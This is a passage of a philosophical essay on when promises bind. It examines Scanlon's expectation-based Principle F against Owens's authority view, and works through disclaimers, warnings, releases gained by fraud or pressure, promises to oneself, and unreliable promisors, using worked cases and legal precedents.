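| After Tom has relied | Preventing or making good the loss, by driving him if necessary | The lift, unless Tom consents |

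Scanlon accepts that a timely warning is enough when a speaker has merely asserted something, because any duty to make an assertion true is a duty to protect people from loss. He requires performance after a promise because people often want assurance about things they can't prepare for. Thomsen gives the example of a mother who asks her elder son to promise that he will look after his brother on a week's trip abroad. If the elder son rings on the third day to say he is leaving his brother to wander around alone, the warning is almost useless to her, because she wanted someone to look after the boy.

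Harold, who wanted his secret kept, is in a similar position. Under L alone, the visitor could free himself with a phone call at any point in the term.

### Why the disclaimer works

Scanlon gives two explanations of why saying "I don't promise" prevents a duty from arising. One is that it would burden speakers too much if they could never mention their intentions without needing permission to change them. The disclaimer lets them avoid this burden. If they leave it out, knowing that the listener wants assurance and believes they are giving it, they can hardly complain about having to perform.

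The burden is real, because listeners often hear more commitment than speakers intend. In Wentworth's forum post *Information vs Assurance*, a friend asks what time he is going to a party, and he says probably around nine. If he turns up at ten, nobody has much reason to mind. But if the friend then asks for a lift and he agrees, the friend can blame him for being late. Wentworth also describes getting angry with a grant fund when information it had given him about his funding turned out to be out of date. He later apologised, because he wants it to be easy for people to tell him things.

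Scanlon's other explanation is that the "moral multiplier" also works in reverse. When Ruth says "I promise", she strengthens Tom's expectation by showing that she recognises a duty to him and takes it seriously. As Owens reads Scanlon, Ruth refuses to recognise that duty if she says "I don't promise", which weakens Tom's expectation until the duty disappears.

But a disclaimer can remove the duty without weakening the expectation. The man in the coach example could tell the organiser that he has now decided to go, so it makes even more sense for her to plan on his coming, but that he still isn't promising. Adding that he isn't promising may not make her any less confident that he will come.

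Owens also describes the opposite case, in which a promise lowers confidence. Suppose someone asks a friend who hates being bound for a lift. The friend is 90% likely to give it if he merely says he will, but only 80% likely if he is made to promise, because he would resent the promise and might seize on an excuse. Both of them know this. If he does promise, he is bound, although the promisee now has less reason to expect the lift. A theory that ties the strength of the duty to the promisee's confidence wrongly implies that he would have a stronger duty if he had merely said he would do it.

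The multiplier would also make late disclaimers too powerful. If "I don't promise" works by reducing Tom's confidence, Ruth should be able to say it on Thursday with the same effect. But Owens observes that when someone already under an obligation says "I can't promise to do it, though I shall try", the obligation remains. The speaker may only be warning that the obligation no longer counts for much in his thinking.

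Scanlon can do better by relying on the wording of F. Its first condition requires the speaker to lead the listener to expect the act *unless the listener consents to its not being done*. If Ruth gives a disclaimer on Monday, Tom expects her to drive him unless she changes her mind, which is a different expectation even if he is just as confident of getting a lift. If she waits until Thursday, she has already led him to expect a lift unless he consents to her not giving one, and it is too late to prevent F from applying.

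This explains the timing, but it raises a problem. Thomsen discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Pratt in which Tyler tells Jenny that he will in all likelihood drive her home from work. He fully intends to, but isn't entirely committed because he may have to leave early. Jenny can be sure of his present intention, but she has no assurance that he will drop it only if she consents. Pratt argues that to have that assurance, she would need to think that Tyler believes he owes her the lift, since it is hard to see what else would give him a reason to drive her that her consent could cancel. The expectation that F protects therefore seems to include the idea of an obligation, which is what an expectation theorist set out to explain.

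### Why don't predictions bind?

Owens objects more generally that if promises bind because people want correct information about what others will do, a prediction that gives the same information should create the same duty. A warning should then be enough in both cases or in neither.

A defender of the information view might say that the woman in Owens's vaccine example was free to go to the party because she was predicting her health, which she didn't control. But listeners often can't tell how much control a speaker has. Suppose someone assures you that your friend Jones will pass his driving test, without revealing that he believes Jones has bribed the examiner. Before the test, the speaker learns that Jones never paid. He could give Jones free lessons or pay the bribe himself, but he owes you only a warning. He might owe you more if he had announced that he intended to make Jones pass.

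The burden on speakers doesn't seem to explain the difference either. A duty to make every prediction come true would discourage people from sharing information. But the man who predicts that he will decide to join the demonstration has as much control over whether he goes as the man who has already decided. Making the prediction true would be no harder for him than carrying out the decision.

A defender could also point to F's clause about consent, since people don't usually make predictions that hold unless the listener agrees otherwise, but Owens constructs an example of one. You want a man to join a march against chlorinating the water supply. Your arguments don't convince him, but he knows he finds you hard to resist, so he predicts he will give in and go as long as you still want him to. He then meets an even more imposing supporter of chlorination and stays at home. He predicted that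 he would go unless you changed your mind, but he hasn't broken any obligation to you.

Some assertions bind more tightly. If a seller assures a buyer that a house has no subsidence, and the house later starts to sink, English law may make the seller pay for repairs or compensate the buyer. Owens treats such a guarantee as a promise to repair or compensate, not as an ordinary assertion. This seems right, because the seller can avoid the liability by telling the buyer to make his own inquiries.

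Statements of intention are harder to classify, as a case from the legal scholar Charles Fried illustrates. A man sells a house but keeps the vacant lot next door, telling the buyer that he intends to build a home for himself there. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a petrol station. Suppose the buyer had wanted assurance about the lot, and that both of them had all the knowledge and aims described in F. According to F, the seller needed the buyer's consent or a special justification before selling. Owens thinks that he need not have wronged the buyer if he was sincere and reasonable and made no promise. (L might still give the buyer a claim to some notice or help, since a petrol station can take a good deal off the value of a house.)

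Owens doesn't regard the vacant lot case as decisive against F, because the buyer can insist that a remark like this, made during the sale of a house, amounted to a promise. The seller could have ruled that out with a disclaimer, but then F wouldn't apply and the case would no longer count against F.

Lewinsohn offers a case that avoids this difficulty. Jacob is in his last year of school, his country is at war, and his father is losing sleep worrying that he might enlist. Jacob reassures his father, without promising anything, by explaining why he doesn't want to go. He objects to how his country is fighting the war, he has had trouble with his shins, and he has fallen in love and plans to go to university with his partner. His father believes him. Then the relationship ends, Jacob hears of boots that would protect his legs, and the enemy brutally kills a close friend, so he decides to enlist.

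Jacob intentionally and openly gave his father full assurance, which his father badly wanted, and he gave no disclaimer. F therefore seems to forbid him to enlist without his father's consent. Lewinsohn thinks this is wrong, because Jacob doesn't owe it to his father to stay at home as he would if he had promised. Jacob may well owe his father a conversation before he enlists, which is roughly what the man in the coach example owes the organiser after a prediction.

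The case is especially awkward for Scanlon because Jacob's father wanted more than information. Like Harold, he wanted something not to happen and to stop worrying about it. So the value to him of being assured can't by itself explain why a promise would have bound Jacob when a sincere explanation didn't.

### After the assurance has gone

Scanlon can reply that Tom may want more on Monday than the promise of a warning. If a promisor could always cancel with a warning, Ruth's promise would assure Tom only that she will either drive him or let him know she won't. Tom may want to settle the matter on Monday and stop thinking about it, and he can do this only if Ruth remains bound even if she later changes her mind. Her duty to drive him after Thursday's call is part of what makes Monday's assurance worth having.

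This reply fits Scanlon's moral theory, under which people should compare general principles rather than weigh each act on the day. If a principle let promisors out with a warning, everyone would lose a kind of assurance they have good reason to want. Ruling this out would burden promisors little, because they can add a disclaimer at the start. So Ruth may have to get up on Saturday to drive Tom, even though he has already lost confidence that she will and driving him can no longer protect it.

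This is a fairly persuasive argument for having the stricter principle. It is less clear that Scanlon can combine it with his account of how a promise produces assurance. To avoid the charge of circularity, he starts from the fact that it is wrong to mislead people about one's intentions. If Tom knows that Ruth takes this seriously, he can infer from her promise that she intends to drive him.

But Ruth could honestly change her mind even if everything Tom has inferred is true. Ruth did intend to drive him on Monday, and on Thursday she truthfully reports that she no longer does. Thomsen reports that Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace ask why the promisee should believe that the intention will *persist*. The problem is worst when the promisor has nothing left to gain. In Hume's example, one farmer wants help with his harvest today in return for helping his neighbour tomorrow, when his own crop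 will already be in. The neighbour needs to know that the first farmer will still have a reason to help then, so it isn't enough to learn that he now intends to.

Scanlon therefore faces a dilemma. If a promise assures Tom only that Ruth now intends to perform, she gives him everything she assured him of by promising sincerely and then promptly warning him that she won't perform. If it assures him that she will perform even if she later wants to back out, he has to believe that her promise will bind her then, and his confidence seems to rest on the duty it was supposed to create.

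A theorist could accept that Ruth becomes bound by knowingly undertaking to drive Tom, and say that the value of assurance explains why people should respect such undertakings. This would deal with the cases of Jacob, who undertook nothing, and the predictors. It would also give Ruth a duty that she can't escape by warning Tom. But Tom's state of mind would no longer sustain her duty, and the theory would be much closer to normative power views such as Owens's.

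### Warnings that help the promisee

A warning can still change what a promisor has to do. In an example from Riedener and Schwind's *The Point of Promises*, Joel wants to find his friend Eve in the crowd at a rally, and she promises to wear her red jacket. She later decides she would prefer her yellow coat, which is just as easy to spot. If she tells him in good time, she can generally wear the yellow coat instead.

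Eve's message matters because without it Joel would be looking for the wrong colour. It doesn't free her by making him expect less. Riedener and Schwind hold that anyone who makes a valid promise communicates a reason for doing the act for the promisee's sake. This reason is the promise's point, and the promisor may substitute another act only if the point clearly favours it at least as much. If the point of Ruth's promise was only to get Tom to the airport, a reliable taxi at her expense might do, but a phone call alone would not. If they had also meant to spend the journey together, the taxi wouldn't do either.

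Their view may leave Ruth another way out, because they argue that a promissory duty weakens as its point fades. For example, a violinist who has promised her neighbour not to play on Sundays becomes less bound as he goes deaf. If Ruth's call leads Tom to book a taxi, he no longer needs a lift by Saturday, so there may be little point in her turning up. But she caused this by announcing that she wouldn't come, and she can hardly claim credit for the precautions she forced him to take. Contract law deals with a similar problem by allowing a party to treat the other party's advance refusal to perform as a breach.

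### Honest and exaggerated warnings

Suppose Ruth breaks her leg on Wednesday and can't drive. Her injury excuses her from driving Tom, even if she forgets to call him. She should still call at once, because she has a separate duty to help him avoid a loss. Under a current-expectation duty, however, the fall in Tom's expectation is enough to end her obligation, so the call would also release a promisor who could easily drive.

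She might get even more relief by exaggerating. Say a mechanic tells her that her car has a 5% chance of breaking down before Saturday, and she tells Tom the chance is 50%. If he believes her and had no other doubts, his confidence falls from 95% to 50%. A duty proportional to his confidence would nearly halve, although the car is as reliable as before she rang.

The general duty not to deceive people rules out this call, as it does the gearbox story, but it doesn't rule out every warning meant to reduce a duty. Ruth could plan to let a coin toss on Saturday morning decide whether she comes, and truthfully tell Tom on Thursday that there is an even chance she won't. She can make almost any warning about her own choices accurate by choosing accordingly. Only a duty that still holds after the warning rules out this tactic.

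People also give pessimistic estimates before they commit to anything. An engineering manager who commented on Wentworth's post says his colleagues in sales treat any date he mentions as a commitment, so he has learned to tell them a project will be ready next quarter when he thinks it will probably be done next month. He has not yet promised a date, and his colleagues get one they can depend on. Still, he misleads them about when he expects to finish, and they may turn away business as a result. He could give them both dates and say which one he is committing to. If he had already promised next month, the same pessimistic estimate would be an attempt to lower the standard he has to meet.

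A fixed duty gives Ruth less reason to warn Tom, because a warning never releases her. A promisor who has decided to break her word may also prefer to put off an unpleasant conversation. The remedy is to let an early warning reduce the harm she has to answer for while leaving her duty to perform in place. If a warning on Thursday would let Tom book a $60 taxi, but a warning on Saturday would come too late to save his $400 flight, Ruth has good reason to call on Thursday even though she will have broken her promise either way. If she also tells him the real reason she won't perform, he can decide whether to release her.

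## Getting the promisee to release you

Suppose Ruth rings Tom on Thursday and, instead of telling him she isn't coming, asks whether he would mind taking a taxi. If he says that's fine, he has released her, and she can sleep in on Saturday without breaking her promise.

Releasing someone from a promise is different from no longer expecting them to keep it. Tom might tell Ruth not to worry about the lift she promised him, yet feel sure she'll come because she always does. If she stays in bed, she surprises him, and perhaps she should have made her plans clearer, but she hasn't broken her promise. If he instead says that he doubts she'll come but is holding her to it, she breaks her promise by staying in bed, even though it doesn't surprise him.

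If only Tom's consent can end the duty, Ruth gains nothing by lowering his expectations, but she may be tempted to get his consent dishonestly.

### The two consent clauses

Consent appears twice in Scanlon's Principle F. In the first condition, Ruth leads Tom to expect that she will drive him unless he consents to her not doing so. In the conclusion, she must drive him unless he consents.

If Tom expects a lift from Ruth unless he agrees otherwise, and he does agree otherwise, she can stay in bed without disappointing the expectation she gave him. If she only warned him that she wasn't coming, she would still disappoint it. Scanlon can therefore explain why release ends the duty while still holding that the duty protects expectations.

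The explanation depends on the first clause picking out something that promisors lead people to expect and that people who merely reassure others do not. Lewinsohn argues that it can't do this without mentioning a promise. He considers four versions of what the speaker leads the listener to expect, which for Ruth would be:

1. "I will drive you."
2. "Either I will drive you or you will agree to my not driving you."
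3. "If I don't drive you, you will have agreed to it."
4. "Even if I lose my other reasons for driving you, I will still do it unless you agree to my not doing it."

Jacob reassured his father that he didn't want to enlist, and later enlisted. He clearly satisfies the "I will" version, which leaves out consent. He also satisfies the "either/or" version, because "I won't enlist" entails "either I won't enlist or you will agree to it", and Lewinsohn thinks nobody can escape an obligation by pointing out that they assured someone of more than it required.

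Perhaps Jacob led his father to expect only that he would stay at home as long as his reasons stayed the same. Lewinsohn replies that promises rest on background assumptions too, since a promisee has reason to expect the act only if the promisor will keep the promise. If every such assumption became a condition, a promisor would have to do what he promised only if he was going to keep his promise, so the promise wouldn't obligate him at all.

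A defender of F could instead accept that Jacob is bound, but then the consent clause could no longer explain why disclaimers work, as Scanlon intends it to. If Jacob had added the disclaimer that it would demean them both if he owed his father a choice that should be his own, his father would have been just as sure that Jacob wasn't going to enlist, so the "either/or" version would still bind Jacob.

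The "if I don't" version is harder to satisfy, but Jacob can meet its condition just by describing how little he wants to go. Suppose he ends his speech by saying that he can't imagine wanting to enlist unless his father begged him to. His father now believes that if Jacob ever does enlist, he will have his father's consent.

The "even if" version comes closest to what a promisee expects, and Lewinsohn tests it with Jonah, an observant eighteen-year-old Jew whose father fears he will choose a secular college over a religious one. Jonah tells his father that he much prefers the religious college, and that a revered local rabbi has announced that Jewish law forbids enrolling in a secular college without parental consent. His father can therefore expect that, even if Jonah's preferences change, he won't attend a secular college without permission. Later they both learn that the rabbi was mistaken.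 Jonah also comes to like a secular college and enrols there against his father's wishes. He may have upset his father, but he hasn't broken a promise or anything like one.

The case works almost as well if only Jonah finds out about the mistake. This matters because, if his father hears about it too, his father loses part of his reason for confidence before Jonah enrols, and someone who believes in a current-expectation duty could say that the duty faded with the confidence. If only Jonah knows, he should probably tell his father, but it's hard to see why he would need his father's permission to enrol. If he had promised, he would need that permission however much his father knew.

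Lewinsohn thinks that to exclude Jonah, the clause would have to be something like "I will do it, unless you release me from the promise that I hereby make, even if my other reasons change". This creates a dilemma for Scanlon. If the clause doesn't mention a promise, F binds people who never made one, but if it does, F only requires people to keep their promises, with the odd exception that they needn't if they failed to make the promisee expect performance. F then no longer explains why promises bind, or why other kinds of assurance don't.

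Southwood and Friedrich offered counterexamples to Scanlon's view in *Promises beyond assurance* (2009), but Lewinsohn objects that they overlooked the consent clause. A year earlier, Richard Parkhill had argued that only a promise could satisfy something close to the "even if" version, but Jonah's case seems to show that this is wrong.

In a separate paper, Lewinsohn has also argued that a power to bind oneself simply by communicating an intention to do so is "naturally unintelligible". This would make it hard for Scanlon to include promising in F as such a power. *Normative powers without conventions* defends the power against that argument. If the defence succeeds, Scanlon could accept the revised clause without invoking a social practice, but his theory would then hardly be an expectation theory.

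### The right to decide

For Owens, the promisee's power to release the promisor is central to what a promise is. When Ruth promises Tom a lift, she gives him the right to require one, and he then decides whether she has to drive. Owens thinks people often want this authority for its own sake, as well as for help with their plans. He calls this an *authority interest*.

In one of his examples, a man promises a friend a lift home, then realises that she is unfit and that the long walk would do her good. If he had only told her that he meant to drive her, it might be reasonable to change his mind, even though she would be disappointed. Because he promised, he has to leave the choice to her, and she can insist on the lift for a bad reason or just because she doesn't want to walk.

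Having authority over an act is different from controlling it. Owens compares the promisee to a smoker who insists on deciding for himself whether to smoke, though he knows he may not stick to his decision. Likewise, a promisee can value the right to a lift while doubting that he'll get one. So an individual promise can bind without raising anyone's expectations.

Owens also argues that expectations can't explain what a promise adds among decent people. Suppose everyone gives other people's interests the weight they deserve. If Ruth says that she intends to drive Tom, he can count on her to consider his plans before she changes her mind. For a promise to make him more confident, she would apparently have to give his expectations more weight than they deserve, and Owens sees no reason why morality should help her do that. A promise that transfers a decision is still useful here, because decent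 people can disagree about what to do.

It's less obvious that people want authority over one another as much as Owens supposes. Harold wanted his secret kept. Tom wants to get to the airport, and may have no wish to be in charge of Ruth's Saturday morning. Owens agrees that people make and accept promises for many reasons. He concedes that no authority interest explains why the daughter in Scanlon's example accepts her mother's promise of a sewing machine, which she does only to avoid giving offence. But he claims that the practice as a whole exists because it serves the interest in authority. That claim is harder to refute with examples, and also harder to confirm.

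Ruth has nothing to gain from Tom's doubts under this theory, however well or poorly it explains why people promise. To be free, she needs Tom, who has the right to decide, to release her.

### What a release is worth

We can use the trust game to calculate how much a promisor stands to gain from being released. In that game, B gets $14 by keeping the money and $10 by rolling. Suppose B has promised to roll and considers himself bound until A releases him. Let *c* be the dollar value he puts on not breaking his word, and *k* the cost of getting A to release him.

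Without a release, B gets 10 if he keeps his promise to roll and 14 − c if he breaks it. With a release, he gets 14 − k. If c is at least 4, he would otherwise have kept his promise, so the release is worth 4 − k to him. If c is less than 4, he would have broken it anyway, and the release is worth c − k because it spares him the guilt.

Lowering A's expectations mainly tempted people who feel moderate guilt, but getting a release also tempts people who feel a lot of it. If B thinks that any "yes" from A frees him, he gains up to $4 by getting one, even if he would never break his word. So scrupulous people have at least as much reason as anyone else to seek a release, and their scruples protect against this temptation only if they also apply to how the release is obtained.

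A has $10 at stake and won't usually give it up without a reason, so B has to offer her one. In the same way, Ruth could tell Tom that her mother is in hospital. She could sulk and remind him of past favours until agreeing is easier than refusing. Or she could falsely tell him that roadworks will make the train an hour faster than driving, so that the lift seems worthless.

The hospital story may even work better if Tom trusts her completely. He has a strong reason to release her if he thinks she would otherwise leave her mother's bedside to drive him, but he may see little point in doing so if he already expects her to break the promise.

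### Releases obtained by fraud or pressure

Courts have had to decide whether a release obtained by a trick counts. In *Ettinger v. Jones*, which Chief Justice Paxson decided for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in 1891, a woman had sued a man for breaking his promise to marry her. He was also in legal trouble over another woman and out on bail. By the plaintiff's account, he told her he would never marry her if the law bound him to, but would "do what is right by you" if she released him. He kissed her and told her not to fret. That evening he brought her a release. She said she couldn't read all of it, he said he couldn't either, and she signed. He then relied on the release in court.

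He denied making any such promises, but the jury believed her and the court upheld the verdict. Paxson accepted that an honestly obtained release would have ended her case. But he thought she could only have understood the man to mean marriage, and he called the man's conduct "mean" as well as fraudulent. The woman knew she was giving something up, but she did so because the man had made what amounted to another promise, leading her to expect that he would marry her once his other troubles were over.

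Lawyers distinguish this from tricking someone about what they are signing. According to Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, a release is void if the person who signs it relies on a fraudulent statement that it is merely a receipt. If fraud leads someone to settle a claim knowingly, Page says they can choose to undo the settlement, though they may first have to offer to return what they received for it. Under the Sixth Circuit's *Wagner v. National Life Ins. Co. of Montpelier, Vt* (1898), a plaintiff can likewise answer a release by showing that the defendant got it by fraud. Duress works similarly. Open Casebook's *Defenses* explains that a person who makes an agreement under threat can ask a court to cancel it or decide to keep it.

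Suppose Tom lets Ruth off because he believes the hospital story. His release might be void, or it might be valid but open to being cancelled once he learns the truth. The difference hardly matters for Ruth. She can't excuse herself on Saturday by saying that he hasn't cancelled the release, because her lie is the reason he hasn't. She should either drive him or tell him the truth and ask again.

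Owens's theory supports this result, since Tom can't properly exercise his authority if Ruth has rigged his reasons for releasing her. Stephen Darwall, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, similarly holds that a promisee must be free to reject a promise, so nobody may force or deceive him into accepting it. It would be strange to protect Tom's freedom when he accepts the promise but not when he releases Ruth from it, especially as he usually has more to lose by then.

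Scanlon can reach the same conclusion by requiring the promisee's consent, like the original promise, to be free and informed. Ruth presumably led Tom to expect a lift unless he *freely* agreed otherwise, and she can't get that agreement by lying to him or threatening him.

A release based on an honest mistake is harder to judge. Suppose Ruth's mother really is in hospital on Thursday, Tom releases Ruth, and on Friday the doctors send her mother home. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick suggests that most people would still regard a promise as binding if the promisee had unintentionally given the promisor a false impression, unless the promise was expressly conditional, though he adds that common sense seems doubtful about such questions. If the same is true of releases, Tom's probably stands, though he may have meant only "if your mother still needs you". Ruth can call Tom to ask. If she doesn't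 because she suspects he would want the lift after all, she is starting to take advantage of his mistake.

It's also hard to say how much pressure is too much. Ruth may tell Tom that she's exhausted and would be grateful to be let off, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres. Threatening to end the friendship falls in between, since she is free to end it but perhaps not to use that threat to get released. Some people can apply pressure without threatening anything. If a manager promises an employee a day off and then asks if she could come in after all, the employee may agree because she's afraid to refuse. A manager who wants a genuine release has to make it safe for her to refuse, and should probably hesitate to ask.

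### When a promisee ought to release

Tom can also misuse his authority. It would be callous to insist on the lift if Ruth's mother really is in hospital and he could easily take a taxi. Molina (2023), in *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation*, describes a traditional view that an unfair burden gives the promisee a reason to release the promisor but leaves the decision entirely to the promisee.

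On this view, Ruth can't release herself just because Tom ought to release her. A real emergency can still justify breaking a promise, whatever the promisee says. But some burdens are worse than mere inconvenience and still don't excuse the promisor, even though a kind promisee would take them seriously. If Ruth could treat her own judgment that Tom ought to let her off as a release, she would have taken back the decision she gave him.

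She could also create a burden on purpose. If she volunteers for a shift that ends at six on Saturday morning, she can truthfully tell Tom that driving him would be miserable. This is like planning to toss a coin and then honestly warning him about the odds. Tom might take pity on her, but he wouldn't owe her a release, because she chose the hardship after promising. If she hides that she volunteered, she misleads him about something he would obviously want to know before deciding.

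It seems wrong to hold people to some promises, even when keeping them would cause no unusual hardship. Hallie Liberto argues that nobody should have authority over certain choices in another person's life. If a friend promises you that she will have a child, for example, you should reject the promise, because she should be able to change her mind without wronging you. Liberto says the same about promises to have sex.

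Heir (2025), in *Promises and Consent*, replies that a promisee may accept a sexual promise because it is implicitly conditional on consent. Such a promise never authorises sex without consent, and a promisor who does not consent owes nothing, not even an apology. This seems to remove the need for a release. But Heir also thinks that the promise rules out some reasons for refusing, such as preferring to spend the evening with friends. Someone who refuses for that reason would still be breaking the promise, and Liberto's objection was that nobody should have this kind of claim on a person's sexual choices.

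Molina suggests that some of these arrangements aren't promises. When Paula agrees to be faithful to her partner John, she owes him fidelity, and he can blame her if she cheats. But she can end the obligation by telling him that she no longer wants it. Molina calls this a *commitment* and says that it has two keys, meaning that either partner can end the obligation. One might object that Paula only gives John an overwhelming reason to release her. Molina thinks this misdescribes Paula's view of her own act, because she takes herself to be ending the obligation herself.

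If Ruth had made Tom a commitment of this kind, Thursday's phone call would have been enough to free her. She would not have needed to lie about the hospital or make him doubt her. But Tom would have had much less to rely on. Such commitments therefore suit relationships that are worth having only while both people want them, but are poorly suited to arrangements like a lift to the airport.

### Promises to oneself

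A promisor who is also the promisee can release himself at will. Thomas Hobbes described this problem in 1651 in *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, where he argued that a sovereign isn't subject to the civil law because he can repeal any law that troubles him. Hobbes wrote that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* sets out Marcus Singer's modern version of the argument. If you have a duty to someone, that person has a right against you and can release you by giving it up. But nobody can release himself from an obligation. Singer concludes that duties to oneself are impossible, and that someone who "promises herself" to go running is only expressing her resolve.

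Many philosophers reply that people can't release themselves from some duties to themselves, such as a duty of self-respect. This may defend those duties, but not promises to oneself, because a promisee can normally waive a promise. Others, including Muñoz (2020) in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, hold that self-release is coherent. Molina's commitments support this position, because Paula seems to be bound until she tells John that she isn't. But Paula must at least tell John, whereas a runner who has promised herself to go out at seven can release herself at five to seven without telling anyone.

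In the trust game's terms, her k is zero. She has no need to deceive or pressure anyone, and her promise binds her only as long as she wants it to. A promise to someone else gets closer to this the more the promisor controls what the other person will agree to. If the manager can always get the employee to agree to a release, the promised day off is worth little more than the manager's present intention to grant it. This is a good reason to discount consent that the promisor has engineered, even when the promisee never finds out or complains.

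People who know they will excuse themselves from a resolution sometimes try to get someone else to hold them to it. Owens imagines a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise not to sell him cigarettes, even if the smoker later tries to release him from the promise. Owens suspects that most people wouldn't know whether the tobacconist wrongs the smoker by giving in, and thinks his theory explains why. The smoker has an interest in deciding whether the tobacconist may sell to him, but he decided one way when he gave up smoking and the other way when he started craving a cigarette.

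Principle F doesn't give the smoker the assurance he wanted either. He wanted it to survive his own change of mind, but F releases the promisor once the promisee consents. The tobacconist can refuse to treat the smoker's plea as a release if he regards the craving as a kind of duress. He would have a stronger case if the smoker were shaking at the counter than if the smoker had calmly decided, a year later, that he missed smoking.

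## Promisors whom nobody believes

Ruth has to warn Tom or get a release from him on Thursday. If she has let him down often enough before, she may not need to do either, because he won't believe the promise she makes on Monday.

Scanlon raises this problem himself, with a case he calls the Profligate Pal. As Roth (2016) tells it in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, a highly unreliable friend asks you for $100 and promises to pay it back next week. You lend it to him to preserve what is left of his dignity, but you don't expect him to repay it.

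Principle F requires the Pal to have led you to expect repayment. He hasn't, so Scanlon accepts that the Pal has no promissory duty to repay. The Pal may owe you a debt of gratitude, but Scanlon calls the money "a gift, tactfully described as a loan" (quoted in Encarnacion 2016, *Contract, From Promise to Commodity*).

If this is right, the Pal has escaped a duty by repeatedly violating it. Encarnacion can't easily think of another moral duty that works this way. For example, people who tell enough harmful lies don't become free to tell more.

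### Is it really a gift?

Encarnacion points out that thinking of a loan as a gift doesn't make it one, just as taxpayers can't make their taxes gifts by thinking of them that way. Even if you have privately decided never to ask for the $100, the Pal still seems to owe it until you tell him.

Shiffrin (2007), in *Promising, Intimate Relationships, and Conventionalism*, doubts that gratitude explains the duty, since people don't normally show gratitude for a present by handing it back. The explanation may also apply too widely, because people usually have some other moral reason, such as kindness, to keep a serious promise. If such a reason can explain away the Pal's promissory duty, it might equally explain away the duties that Scanlon does recognise.

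In Shiffrin's version of the story, the lender thinks the Pal is sincere but hopelessly unrealistic, and tells him, "I am not a charitable giver." The lender wants him to shape up and repay the money because they have made a deal. It would be odd to call this loan a gift.

Shiffrin also changes the case of Harold, who wanted his secret kept. In the new version, he greatly overestimates how interesting the secret is, so he expects his friend to blurt it out and tells her so. If she promised to keep quiet, she still seems bound to do so, even though she owes him no gratitude and telling everyone might even be kind, because he would discover that nobody cares.

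Encarnacion compares two versions of a case to isolate what a promise adds. A small town's only licensed plumber is always late. In the first version, a customer asks him to promise to come at noon on the dot. He promises, she doesn't believe him, and he arrives very late. In the second, he says that he has a duty to be punctual and will try his hardest, but can't promise because he has broken too many promises already. He is just as late. Encarnacion thinks he does something worse in the first version. The customer's expectations can't explain the difference, because she expects him to be late in both. His professional duties can't explain it either, because they are also the same.

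Encarnacion admits that not everyone will share this judgment. The plumber who refuses to promise is also more candid, which may explain some of the difference, but only the plumber who promised has to answer the complaint "you promised".

### Four loans and a lottery win

Suppose the Pal borrows $100 from his friend Nora on four occasions and never repays her. He asks for each new loan the day before the previous one falls due. Nora's confidence in him equals the share of his past promises that he has kept. Before the first loan he had kept four out of five, so she starts at 80%. The first three defaults lower her confidence to 67%, 57% and 50%. She counts as having assurance if she is at least 60% confident.

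| Loan | Confidence when he promises | Confidence when the money is due | Current-expectation duty | Principle F | Fixed duty that needs no belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | Bound | Bound | Bound |
| 3 | 67% | 57% | Free | Bound | Bound |
| 4 | 57% | 50% | Free | Free | Bound |

The Pal, who has borrowed $400 from Nora, then wins the lottery. If promises create fixed duties whether or not anyone believes them, he owes her $400. Under F he owes her $300, because she believed his first three promises when he made them. Under a current-expectation duty he was bound to repay only the first two loans when they fell due. Even those duties may have lapsed now that she no longer expects repayment, although he might owe her $200 for having disappointed her.

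If the duty varied with Nora's confidence, it would weaken gradually instead of disappearing. When the fourth loan fell due, the duty would be five-eighths as strong as it was for the first.

Under F, Nora's later doubts don't cancel the Pal's obligation to repay the third loan, but F can't oblige him to repay the fourth, because she already doubted him when he asked for it.

### What a bad reputation costs

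The Pal would rarely profit from becoming unreliable on purpose. In the trust game, B gains $4 by keeping the money after promising to roll. But if a later partner hears about it and stays out, B gets $5 instead of the $10 he could have had by performing, so he loses more than he gained by cheating.

A promisor benefits more from a bad reputation when people have to deal with him anyway. The plumber keeps his customers because they have nobody else to call. Encarnacion retells a case from Southwood and Friedrich in which a father sincerely promises to come to his daughter Daisy's football match but goes drinking with friends instead. He had never been to one, so she hadn't got her hopes up. Daisy can't switch to a more reliable father, and if her doubts release him from his promise, she loses both his company and her claim to have the promise kept.

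An unreliable promisor also loses a way to control his own behaviour. Encarnacion imagines that the Pal has a 40% chance of doing something good for him if he merely intends to do it, but a 51% chance if he gives someone else the right to demand it. He could get this benefit by promising if promises were binding even when nobody believed them, but under F someone has to believe him first.

Reliable people can also lose the power to bind themselves by promising, through no fault of their own. In Encarnacion's story, the plumber retires and his son takes over the business. The son is punctual, but false rumours have convinced the town that he is even worse than his father. He promises a customer that he will come at noon, and he does, though she didn't believe him. F implies that he was never bound to come, because she didn't expect him to.

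Shiffrin adds that people with bad records need to make binding promises to improve. If a person's promises don't count until others trust him, he can't show that he has learned to keep them. Announcing plans and carrying them out would give people some evidence about him, but he wouldn't owe those acts to anyone, so he would be practising a different skill.

It would also be strange if the Pal's reputation released him but not the people who deal with him. Hobbes held that someone who has agreed to perform first can't back out for fear that the other party will cheat, unless the fear comes from something that happened after the agreement. He reasoned that a worry which didn't stop a man from promising shouldn't stop him from performing (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this rule, if you knowingly promise the Pal a loan, you can't later cite his well-known record as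 a reason to refuse it. It seems unfair to let him cite the same record as a reason not to repay you.

### A circle of belief and duty

Even a promisor with a spotless record may have trouble giving assurance in the way Scanlon describes. In *Promises and Practices Revisited*, Wallace and Kolodny (2003) object that his account is circular. van Roojen quotes their argument, which for Ruth and Tom runs as follows:

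1. Tom can get assurance from F only if F already obliges Ruth to drive him.
2. F obliges Ruth to drive him only if she has already led him to expect that she will.
3. She has led him to expect it only if he already has assurance that she will drive him.
4. So Tom must already have assurance from some source other than F.

If there is no other source, Tom can't tell whether to believe her. She has a duty if and only if he believes her.

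Suppose Tom again needs 60% confidence for assurance, and Ruth is 90% likely to drive him if she has a duty to and 30% likely otherwise. If he is 90% confident that she will, he has assurance, so she has the duty and is 90% likely to drive him. If he is 30% confident, he lacks assurance, so she has no duty and is 30% likely to drive him. His confidence is accurate in both cases because it determines whether she has the duty.

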